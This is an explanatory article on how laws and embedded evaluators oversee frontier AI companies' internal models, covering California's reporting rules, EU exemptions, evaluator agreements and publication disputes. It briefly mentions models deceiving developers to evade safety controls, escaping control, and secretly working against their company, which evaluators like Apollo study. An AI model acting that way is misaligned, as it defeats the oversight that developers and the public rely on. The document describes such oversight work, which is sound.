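California's rule covers catastrophic risks, so a company could make a decisive advance without having to report it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, through events such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that made AI research five times faster would not meet that definition on speed alone. It would qualify only if the company itself concluded that the model also created one of the listed dangers.

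California also requires developers to report some incidents involving internal models. A developer has 15 days to tell the state if a model deceives it to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

The EU's law is weaker on internal models. It exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. A company planning to sell a model in Europe has to notify the Commission once it knows the model will pass the threshold, which can be before training ends. But a company that kept the model for its own researchers could argue that this requirement didn't apply.

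### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a voluntary commitment to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would see models during training and speak to staff, which could reveal an advance long before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same voluntary commitment. On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House document that included a weaker voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

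Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years and that many details of how the evaluators will operate are unsettled. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR's review of Anthropic does not count towards the promise, because the review began earlier and Anthropic treats it as separate.

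OpenAI has gone further in practice, although not as far as Altman promised. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI will give the evaluators some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that their access falls short of an employee's. That seems right, since an evaluator who has to justify each request may never learn of a project nobody mentions.

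The two sides have also argued about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it wants only to remove confidential information. Under its agreement with Apollo, it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

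### What officials know and the public doesn't

Reports to California's Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary, but with the information anonymised and combined. Officials could learn of a worrying internal model in one quarter, while the public might read months later that an unnamed company had reported something. Officials may also be behind, because the reports come only every three months. If AI is improving at twice its old rate, they can miss what would once have been six months' worth of progress.

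Evaluators can narrow this gap only as far as their agreements allow. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster too.

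That is a good reason for withholding a training method, but a weaker one for withholding a model's capabilities, because rivals learn much less from a test score than from a method. The release of o1 showed, however, that rivals can learn which research to pursue even from a result. Kokotajlo proposes that once a company's models reach an agreed test score, it should publish its best internal results on every measure of interest and let at least 10,000 outside researchers use its internal models under heavy monitoring.
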